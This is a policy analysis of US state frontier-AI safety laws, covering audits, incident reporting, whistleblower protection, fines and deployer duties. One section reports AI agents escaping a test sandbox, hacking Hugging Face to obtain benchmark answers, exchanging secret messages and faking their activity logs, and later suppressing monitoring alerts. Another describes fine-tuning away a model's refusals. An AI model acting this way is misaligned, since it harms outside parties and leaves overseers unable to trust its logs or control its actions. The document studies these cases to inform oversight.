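| 9 June 2025 | Second amended version, S. 6953-B | No |
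| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass S. 6953-B | No |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs it | No |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the replacement text | No |

Legislators removed the audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act between 3 and 9 June 2025, before either house voted. The New York State Senate's version of 3 June contains a full audit clause, but the version printed on 9 June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has none. Hochul's later negotiations changed much else in the act, but the audit clause was removed six months before she signed it. The replacement text from the New York State Senate requires developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The dates up to the first signature come from the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, and the description of the original bill comes from MultiState's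 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The reason is less certain than the date, but MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.

The same amendment weakened the protocol in a way that would have hampered any future auditor. The 3 June version required developers to write their protocols in enough detail for a third party to check compliance readily. The 9 June version instead required the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act, which makes little sense because third parties no longer had a role.

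Other accounts missed the change. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties that legislators had approved. The mistake had more effect in California, where the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited New York's audit requirement as a reason to add one to SB 53. In its July analysis, the committee wrote that the RAISE Act had passed both houses with the requirement, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. New York had dropped the requirement five weeks earlier, but the committee's footnote links to the first amended version of the bill.

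### The audit that SB 53 had for a summer

Senator Wiener agreed to SB 53's short-lived audit clause in that committee. The first audits would have been due in 2030. His earlier bill, SB 1047, had also required a third-party auditor.

The committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam. It also cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm from its products, and argued that independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis if governments had required them earlier. The energy comparison is loose because an auditor checking whether an oil company had followed its own policies would not necessarily have published the company's climate research.

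The clause was gone by 11 September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again. The analysis lists its removal first among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, were still listed as opposed unless the bill was amended further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

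California's and New York's abandoned clauses make useful comparisons with the two surviving ones.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Michigan HB 4668 | RAISE Act, 3 June 2025 draft | SB 53, July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 2028 | From 2026, as introduced | From the act's effective date | From 2030 |
| Failures reported | Material deviations | Any non-compliance | Any non-compliance found | Substantial non-compliance |
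| Auditor reports unclear promises | No | Yes | No, but the protocol had to be specific enough to check | Yes |
| Express ban on financial interests | Yes | None in the official summary | No | No |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Report, with any redactions by the auditor | Redacted report | Only anonymised, combined information |
| What the state can see | Redacted report | Unredacted report, on request | Report redacted only where federal law requires | Summary sent by the auditor |

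Illinois has the strongest rules on independence, while the New York draft would have let the state see much more of the findings. Only the California draft made the auditor responsible for sending its findings to the state. It also barred the auditor from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, and set a fine for breaches. In Illinois, findings reach the government through the developer, and the act contains no penalty for a dishonest or careless auditor.

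### Standards and auditors

SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to published rules on matters such as how to sample transactions and how much evidence an opinion requires. Frontier AI safety has no equivalent. Given the same 1,000 account reviews, one competent auditor could check 50 and another could check all of them, and both could claim to have followed best practice.

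Commenters on the draft California frontier policy report in March 2025 had raised the same difficulty. According to the committee's July analysis, they said that the field was immature, with no evaluation standards or developed science of measurement, and that outsiders had trouble getting access to the models. Legislators heard similar concerns about several other California bills on AI auditing.

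SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards, but SB 315 does not assign this task to any body. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency can recommend changes to the act in a yearly report, but the first report is not due until January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins.

The California committee gave the audit market four years to develop after the law took effect. It argued that the requirement was partly meant to create demand, because no audit industry would grow without customers and government can help build a market that serves the public. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months from signature. A fixed date gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people now. But if too few auditors are ready, developers will have to choose between an inexperienced auditor and a late audit, and the act has no procedure for extending the deadline.

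California's SB 53 does not require developers to use auditors, but in September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which also concerns outside checks on AI. Virginia's SB 384 provides for a study of independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state would rely on to check AI systems. A registry can help developers find auditors and help states keep track of who is doing audits. It does not define a good audit, so Illinois will still need a standard from another source.

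### Who pays the auditor

The ban on result-based fees stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who expects to earn $2 million a year from a client stands to lose $10 million over five years if it is replaced.

The small number of clients makes the pressure worse. If ten companies needed audits and a specialist firm audited three of them, losing one could cost it a third of its income. A large accounting firm could absorb the loss more easily, but it might also sell the developer tax advice or consulting worth far more than the audit. SB 315 does not expressly forbid that. Its requirement to disclose conflicts of interest would reveal some of these relationships if the auditor recognised them as conflicts and the developer did not redact them.

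The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has more detailed rules for similar audits. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the following 12. No firm may audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. As in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result.

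The European law also has stricter rules on what follows an audit. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Illinois could copy both the waiting periods and the duty to respond without resolving any of the scientific questions about AI safety. These rules reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit but don't end it, because European platforms still choose and pay their own auditors. To end it, a state could assign auditors itself and recover the cost from developers, much as Illinois already charges them for running the act.

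### Cost

A rough calculation gives a sense of what an audit might cost. The staffing and the hourly rate here are assumptions for illustration.

| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 10 |
| Weeks of full-time work | 8 | 16 |
| Hours in total | 1,280 | 6,400 |
| Cost at $400 an hour | $512,000 | $2.56 million |

Large frontier developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so even the large audit would cost the smallest of them about half of one per cent of a year's revenue. The time its staff spend finding records and answering questions might double that figure. The total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but it is more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money might skip its first audit.

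Cost is a stronger objection if several states adopt different audit rules. A developer might need one report on substantial compliance for Illinois and another listing every breach for Michigan. Most of the underlying work could serve both reports, but only if the states accepted the same firm and audit period.

### Objections and support from industry

TechNet objected that the Illinois audit would be too subjective, and it was right that national standards are missing. The Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, had similarly objected that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lacked clear thresholds and left too much to interpretation. An auditor judging whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" would face the same problem.

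Much of the subjectivity, though, comes from the companies. The auditor in the worked example can't judge whether safeguards are "appropriate" because the developer chose such a vague word. A developer can reduce an auditor's discretion by naming its tests, setting numerical limits and stating what will happen when a model exceeds them. Some discretion would remain because the legislature chose the terms "substantially complied" and "material".

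SB 315 also allows for the national standards that TechNet wants. A developer may comply by following federal rules that the Illinois agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, those rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. The audits must also cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit leaves out. A federal law modelled on SB 53, which requires disclosure but not audits, would not qualify.

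Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, so the industry was not united against audits. According to the California frontier policy report, outside verification lets a developer show that it follows good practice, which may reduce its exposure to lawsuits, and puts pressure on competitors whose practices are worse. A company that already spends heavily on safety has an interest in making its rivals prove that they do the same. An audit serves that interest only if it distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. If a vague protocol gets as clean a report as a precise one, the careful company pays for the audit and gains no advantage over its rivals.

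## Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

An audit covers a developer's past year. If something goes wrong between audits, the state usually learns of it from the developer's incident report or from an employee who comes forward. Under the three enacted laws, the state's main remedy is then to sue for a fine.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

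1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

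The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same list. New York's definition is also identical, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

Every item except deception requires harm that has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader, but a late amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

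California gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds logs on Monday showing that a model has tricked the company's monitoring software, and managers confirm it on Friday. The Illinois report is due on Thursday, a day before the managers confirm the incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and has 15 days from then.

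California and Illinois have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that out. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, which usually involve harm that has already happened. If a developer notices a user getting a model's help with a nerve agent for an attack next week, the rule doesn't apply yet, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

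The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to, and neither act expressly lets the receiving agency demand more information. Members of the public can also file reports, but California's office doesn't have to review them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

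The first serious test of this definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents exploit software flaws. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to find the benchmark's answers.

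Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, puts the attack's length at about two and a half days.

Three of the four kinds of incident clearly did not occur. The weight-theft and loss-of-control provisions both require death or injury, and nobody died or was injured, so neither applies, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The financial damage was limited, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The fourth kind, deception, has several elements that must all be present.

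**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this element was met. Public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the agents had arguably just used every available means to solve the task. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who made the related argument that talk of "rogue" models confuses autonomy with a faulty reward for a task that people had given the AI.

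New evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. It found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. Developers use these logs to check what agents have done, so faking them looks very much like using a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring.

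Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", but the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. That exception probably does not apply here. The intrusion began in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking within the sandbox, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack an outside business.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and although better autonomous hacking increases the risk, so do most improvements in AI. But the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both when they attacked a real company, and the statute requires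 only an increased risk of catastrophe.

The word "increased" also needs a baseline. OpenAI already knew that its models were capable hackers, so it could say that the intrusion demonstrated nothing new. On that reading, a developer has less to report if it already believes its model is dangerous.

A report was therefore not clearly required, though the case for one became stronger once the faked logs were public. A cautious company would have filed, but one that didn't could defend its decision.

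California officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their findings, so his answer doesn't show how the office would treat the hack now. If the hack qualified, OpenAI had to report it by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after its public announcement.

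At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

OpenAI voluntarily published its own account of the attack, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and SB 53's incident clause doesn't require developers to look for incidents.

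A later event may fit the definition better. The complaint notes that in early October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If they did so by deception, the evaluation exception would not apply, because the agents were in use inside the company, but the question of catastrophic risk would remain.

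### Proposals for a wider reporting duty

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the deception clause requires a developer to establish that a model was deceptive and that risk has increased before it must report, although reports are meant to help officials find out such things. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event would change the state's understanding of the risks. Developers would then have to report theft of model weights, loss of control, unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and security failures, even if no one was injured.

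They also want fuller reports. For the Hugging Face intrusion, officials would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took to stop and whether there had been earlier warnings. The short statement required by SB 53 need not include any of this.

A state office should be able to handle the volume of incident reports. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this is the company's own count of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If ten companies each filed 80 reports in a year and an official spent five hours on each, the reports would take 4,000 hours, or a year's work for about two full-time staff, although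 the few serious cases would need much more time than the rest.

Officials would therefore need a way to sort reports by urgency. Ziosi says California must decide early how to triage incident information, and expects incidents to become more frequent and consequential. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice while they are still containing an incident, followed by a full report, and report less urgent events in periodic filings. They also want the state to have the power to adjust the categories by regulation and to investigate when a report is inadequate.

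OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring during training and evaluation closely matches the Hugging Face incident, because it covers conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls", as quoted by Engadget. Monitoring would make a company more likely to notice an escape, but the state would still need to require reporting in order to hear about it.

In September, the sponsors of the three enacted laws, Wiener, Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, urged AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than government could act.

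### What an employee may report

An employee may know about a danger long before it becomes a reportable incident. California protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include a researcher who monitors agents during tests, but probably not a data-centre technician who notices strange network traffic. An earlier draft covered contractors, but legislators removed them late in the bill's passage.

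The technician can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53 or another statute. SB 53 adds protection for covered employees who report a danger that may not break any law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no harm has occurred, so an employee may be able to tell the Attorney General about stolen weights or escaped agents that the company has no duty to report.

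California's law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with the power to investigate. Its list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports. Illinois adds its emergency management agency, but neither state's list includes journalists.

Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees who use it need only believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. To update someone it can't identify, a company would need something like a numbered case on a secure website. Anonymity would still offer little protection if only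 four people knew about a failed test, because the company could easily narrow down who reported it.

Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she reports a danger. In California, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", by showing it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues and award her legal fees if she wins.

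Illinois's engrossed text bans retaliation but has no equivalent rules on proof or fees, and its list of punishable violations omits retaliation. A dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections related to frontier models, in an act its governor signed on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker.

Michigan's bill covers more people. According to the Michigan Legislature's analysis, it includes corporate officers, all employees, and any contractors or unpaid advisers who work on critical risk. They could report to a state or federal authority that the developer's activities pose a critical risk, but the section does not mention reports that the developer has merely broken the act.

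An employee who suffered retaliation would have 90 days to sue and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that she "was about to make a protected report". From that wording, the burden seems meant for someone fired before she could report, who might need a draft email or a note of a call to a lawyer as evidence. But read literally, it applies to everyone who sues. An employee would lose if the judge thought it only 60% likely that she had been about to report, although that would be enough under the ordinary standard.

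The bill's civil fine for violating these protections is at most $500, less than half a day's pay for a researcher earning $300,000 a year. The main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee, which could bring reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs.

### How large the fines are

In California and Illinois, only the state Attorney General can sue for the main fines, and Michigan's bill would give its Attorney General the same role.

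| | California | Illinois | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation |
| What a developer can be fined for | Missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking its own safety protocol | The same, plus failing to have an audit | Breaking the rules on safety protocols or audits |
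| Court orders in the act itself | Only to protect whistleblowers | None listed | Yes |

New York's maximum penalties match those of Illinois. The official summary of the Michigan bill does not expressly apply the fine to the rules on transparency reports, which may be an oversight.

None of these texts explains how to count violations. A developer that releases four models without transparency reports has probably committed four violations. But if a developer promised to review suspicious accounts within a day and reviewed 30 of them late, a court could treat that as one failure to follow the protocol or as 30, so the maximum fine in California could be $1 million or $30 million. The fine must reflect the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for filing a form late.

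For a large developer, $1 million is a small sum. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Developer's yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
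| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | About 10 minutes | $1.5 billion |

Late amendments cut SB 53's top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California committee's analysis. Even $10 million would have been only 0.02% of revenue for the largest company in the table.

Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit by the state can force a company to hand over internal documents, unsettle its customers and supply evidence for other claims. These effects may matter more than the fine to a company that depends on public trust. But they occur only if the state sues, so a company that expects to go undetected has little reason to worry about them.

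### Court orders and the case against OpenAI

SB 53 does not expressly authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction against an unsafe release or test. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It can matter more than a fine because a company can't pay a fixed sum and carry on as before.

The caption of Bonta's November complaint against OpenAI cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state is seeking injunctions, restoration of money or property, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from any proven misconduct.

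The complaint also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It names two OpenAI entities, so the state would have to prove 200 violations against both to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. To illustrate, if a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a separate violation by both entities, the total would be $3.5 million. Disgorgement and the injunctions could cost OpenAI far more.

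Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. The state claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalises a developer for both, but only if the policies are part of its safety protocol and the statements concern catastrophic risk or the protocol. The state doesn't have to prove either condition under unfair competition law. It may also be able to use that law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices, to seek an injunction over a breach of SB 53 itself, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

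OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it barely addresses the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

No legal action seeking a fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until 2027. States have so far relied on general law. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its case. The coalition that wrote to the company about Hugging Face had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

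Michigan's bill would give the Attorney General the strongest power to intervene. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction over a breach of the protocol or audit rules. If a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, the Attorney General could seek one without showing any breach. A judge might then order the company to take a model offline or suspend a test.

Michigan's Attorney General would have difficulty finding out about an incident in time, because the state's bill has no general duty to report incidents and its transparency reports arrive at least a month after the events they cover. The Attorney General would probably depend on a whistleblower or the victim, and would also need evidence that a critical risk was imminent. The Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody and did limited financial damage, probably would not have provided that evidence.

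### Private lawsuits and the Illinois liability shield

Proposed legislation in Minnesota would also allow private lawsuits. That would reduce the risk that a busy or reluctant attorney general leaves the law unenforced, though companies could be sued over minor paperwork errors that hurt no one. Illinois's SB 315 expressly creates no private right to sue over violations of the act, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so people injured by a model could still sue its developer for negligence (failing to take reasonable care).

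Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have removed that option in the worst cases. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

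To qualify for the shield, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report at the time of release.

A developer with a similar protocol could also meet the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. These conditions applied to a new model only if the developer reasonably foresaw a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

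Suppose a developer's protocol promises one short test for biological risk. The company runs the test, misses a weakness that a more careful laboratory would have found, and releases the model. A terrorist then uses the model to make a weapon that kills 150 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that a reasonable company would have tested more thoroughly. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness, roughly that the company knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. If the weapon had killed or seriously injured only 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the bill's protection from negligence claims would not have applied.

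The argument for such a shield is that it rewards disclosure. Protection from a billion-dollar claim gives a developer a much stronger reason to publish a protocol than the threat of a $1 million fine does, and clear rules might make the risk easier to insure. But SB 3444 required little in return, since the protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of each subject, including what the developer "may" do when a model crosses a threshold. A company could have written an undemanding protocol, followed it and gained protection from the claims that give it the strongest financial reason to be careful.

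Illinois enacted SB 315, which has no liability shield, five months after Cunningham introduced it. SB 3444 would have shielded only developers, so injured people could still have sued a hospital or software company that used a developer's model, and would have had good reason to sue it instead of the developer.

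## What deployers control and which laws already reach them

A hospital or software company that uses a developer's model has no safety duties under the three enacted laws or Michigan's bill, even though it makes many of the decisions that determine whether the model does harm. The developer chooses what the model learns and which requests it refuses, but the deployer usually chooses which systems the model can reach, what it may do there and who watches it.

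### Who controls each safeguard

The developer starts adding safeguards during training. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can also decide who gets an account and run filters, which are separate programs that check each request and answer. The deployer writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and sets permissions that limit what the model can do with each tool. Once the model is running, both companies can monitor it and either can stop it.

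The same model can be much more or less dangerous depending on its permissions. A pharmacy chain's website assistant needs to read the stock records to say whether a medicine is available. With read-only access, the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. If it can also place orders, a customer could trick it into buying 10,000 boxes of a drug the chain doesn't need.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its controls, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, accounts or monitoring. The table compares a security firm that rents a model through an API with a start-up that downloads one and fine-tunes it.

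| Safeguard | Security firm using an API | Start-up using downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training and refusals | Developer | Developer at first; the start-up can undo the refusals |
| Custody of the weights | Developer | Start-up, and everyone else who has a copy |
| Filters | Developer; the firm can add its own | Start-up, if it installs any |
| Access | Developer approves the firm; the firm approves its staff | Start-up |
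| Standing instructions | Firm, within the developer's limits | Start-up |
| Connected tools and permissions | Firm | Start-up |
| Monitoring | Developer and firm, each with a partial view | Start-up |
| Shutdown | Either company | Start-up for its own copy; nobody for all copies |

### A security firm that rents an agent

Suppose a hospital hires the security firm to look for weaknesses in its network and signs a permission form that lists 40 servers. The firm uses an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. In a file, the agent finds a password that works on one of the 40 servers and also on a server that belongs to the hospital's billing supplier, which never agreed to a test.

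Several safeguards might stop the agent from logging in to the supplier's server:

- The developer may have trained the model to stop when it reaches a system outside its task, but the model has to recognise that it has done so.
- The developer's filter can examine the login command. Without the hospital's list, though, it can't tell a permitted login from a burglary.
- The firm can set a network rule that blocks every connection except those to the 40 servers.
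- The firm can require a person to approve the use of any password the agent finds.

The network rule is the most dependable of these because it works whatever the model does. Only the firm can set it, since only the firm and the hospital know which servers are on the list.

Monitoring also needs both companies. The developer sees requests from thousands of customers, so it could notice that one account had attacked thirty unrelated businesses in a week. The firm sees only its own work but knows what it has permission to do. If something goes wrong, the developer can suspend the account within minutes, but any program the agent has already installed on a server will keep running until somebody removes it. The firm is better placed to find that program.

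### A start-up that removes the refusals

The start-up wants to sell an assistant that never refuses a request. It downloads an open frontier model and fine-tunes it on examples of an assistant answering requests that the original model would have refused. At the prices used earlier, a fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, and removing refusals may cost much less.

Research suggests that this is hard to prevent once the weights are public. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning undid safeguards added after a model's main training much more easily than it undid the effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Even models trained on filtered data could use such material if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

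Only the developer can therefore install the most durable safeguard, and it must do so before it publishes anything. But the start-up chooses whether to add the search tool. A developer that releases weights has to judge in advance what a stranger could do with the model once its safeguards are removed and it is connected to the internet, because the developer can't cut off access later by closing an account.

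### How laws and bills divide the duties

All four state texts leave deployers out. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before New York amended its act, notes that the act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The replacement text doesn't either. The security firm is outside all four texts, and so is the start-up unless a court counts the model's original training towards the start-up's total.

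Other laws and bills have drawn the line elsewhere.

| Law or bill | Who has duties | Security firm | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers, computing providers, auditors | No | No, but the developer had to consider modified versions |
| Illinois HB 4705 (stalled) | Frontier developers, large chatbot providers | No | Only if its chatbot is large enough |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools for important decisions about people | No | Only if its product influences such decisions |
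| EU AI Act guidance | Providers, including some modifiers | No | Probably not |
| Michigan HB 4667 (proposed) | Anyone with criminal intent | No, if the client consents | Only if it intends its customers to commit crimes |

**SB 1047** would have required companies that rent out large clusters of chips to run "know your customer" checks, like those a bank runs on people opening an account. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, these companies would also have needed the ability to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. The rules would have covered a company preparing a huge training run, but probably not the start-up, whose fine-tuning needs only a few chips for a short time.

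A late version of California's *SB 1047* dealt with the start-up's product through the original developer. It barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable critical harm. A developer couldn't meet that test by showing that its model refused dangerous requests at release if anyone could cheaply remove the refusals afterwards. The bill placed the duty on the last company able to prevent the problem, but it also required that company to predict what strangers would do with its model.

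**HB 4705.** Representative Daniel Didech's bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, comes closest to giving deployers a safety protocol of their own. A "large chatbot provider" has yearly revenue of at least $25 million and offers a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors are likely to use. It would have had to:

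- publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing risks to children;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments before putting a new or substantially modified foundation model into the chatbot;
- report a child's death or injury to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering the incident.

Large frontier developers remained responsible for catastrophic risk and, according to the bill's synopsis, were the only companies subject to audits. The bill would have barred them from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, a ban much like the one New York abandoned. It also treated a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model as its developer, so a frontier developer could not have escaped the law by selling the model to a company that had never trained one.

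The child-safety part has a serious drafting problem. Suppose a company with $40 million in revenue rents a model from OpenAI and uses it to run a companion chatbot with three million users. The company counts as a large chatbot provider. But the bill defines a child safety risk as one that arises when a frontier developer's model is part of a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". OpenAI does not operate this chatbot, so read literally, the bill gives the company no child safety risk to assess and no injury to report. The drafters surely didn't intend that, since the separate category for chatbot providers would then have an effect only on companies that were already frontier developers.

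### Colorado's rules for decisions about people

Colorado is the clearest example of a state dividing duties between developers and deployers, though for a different kind of harm. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required yearly impact assessments and risk management programmes. The act never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to start on 30 June.

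Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone, such as one about a job, a home or insurance. It would not cover the pharmacy chain's website assistant when it answers questions about opening hours, but the chain would have duties if it used the same model to rank job applicants. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

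The replacement law requires developers to give deployers understandable documentation of a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). A developer that knew its tool was unreliable at scoring people with gaps in their employment history would have to tell the pharmacy chain. Deployers have their own transparency and record-keeping duties, and consumers gain certain rights.

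California's law has no equivalent. A frontier developer must list a model's intended uses and general restrictions in a public transparency report, which deployers can read. But the developer doesn't have to tell the security firm what the agent tends to do when it finds a stray password.

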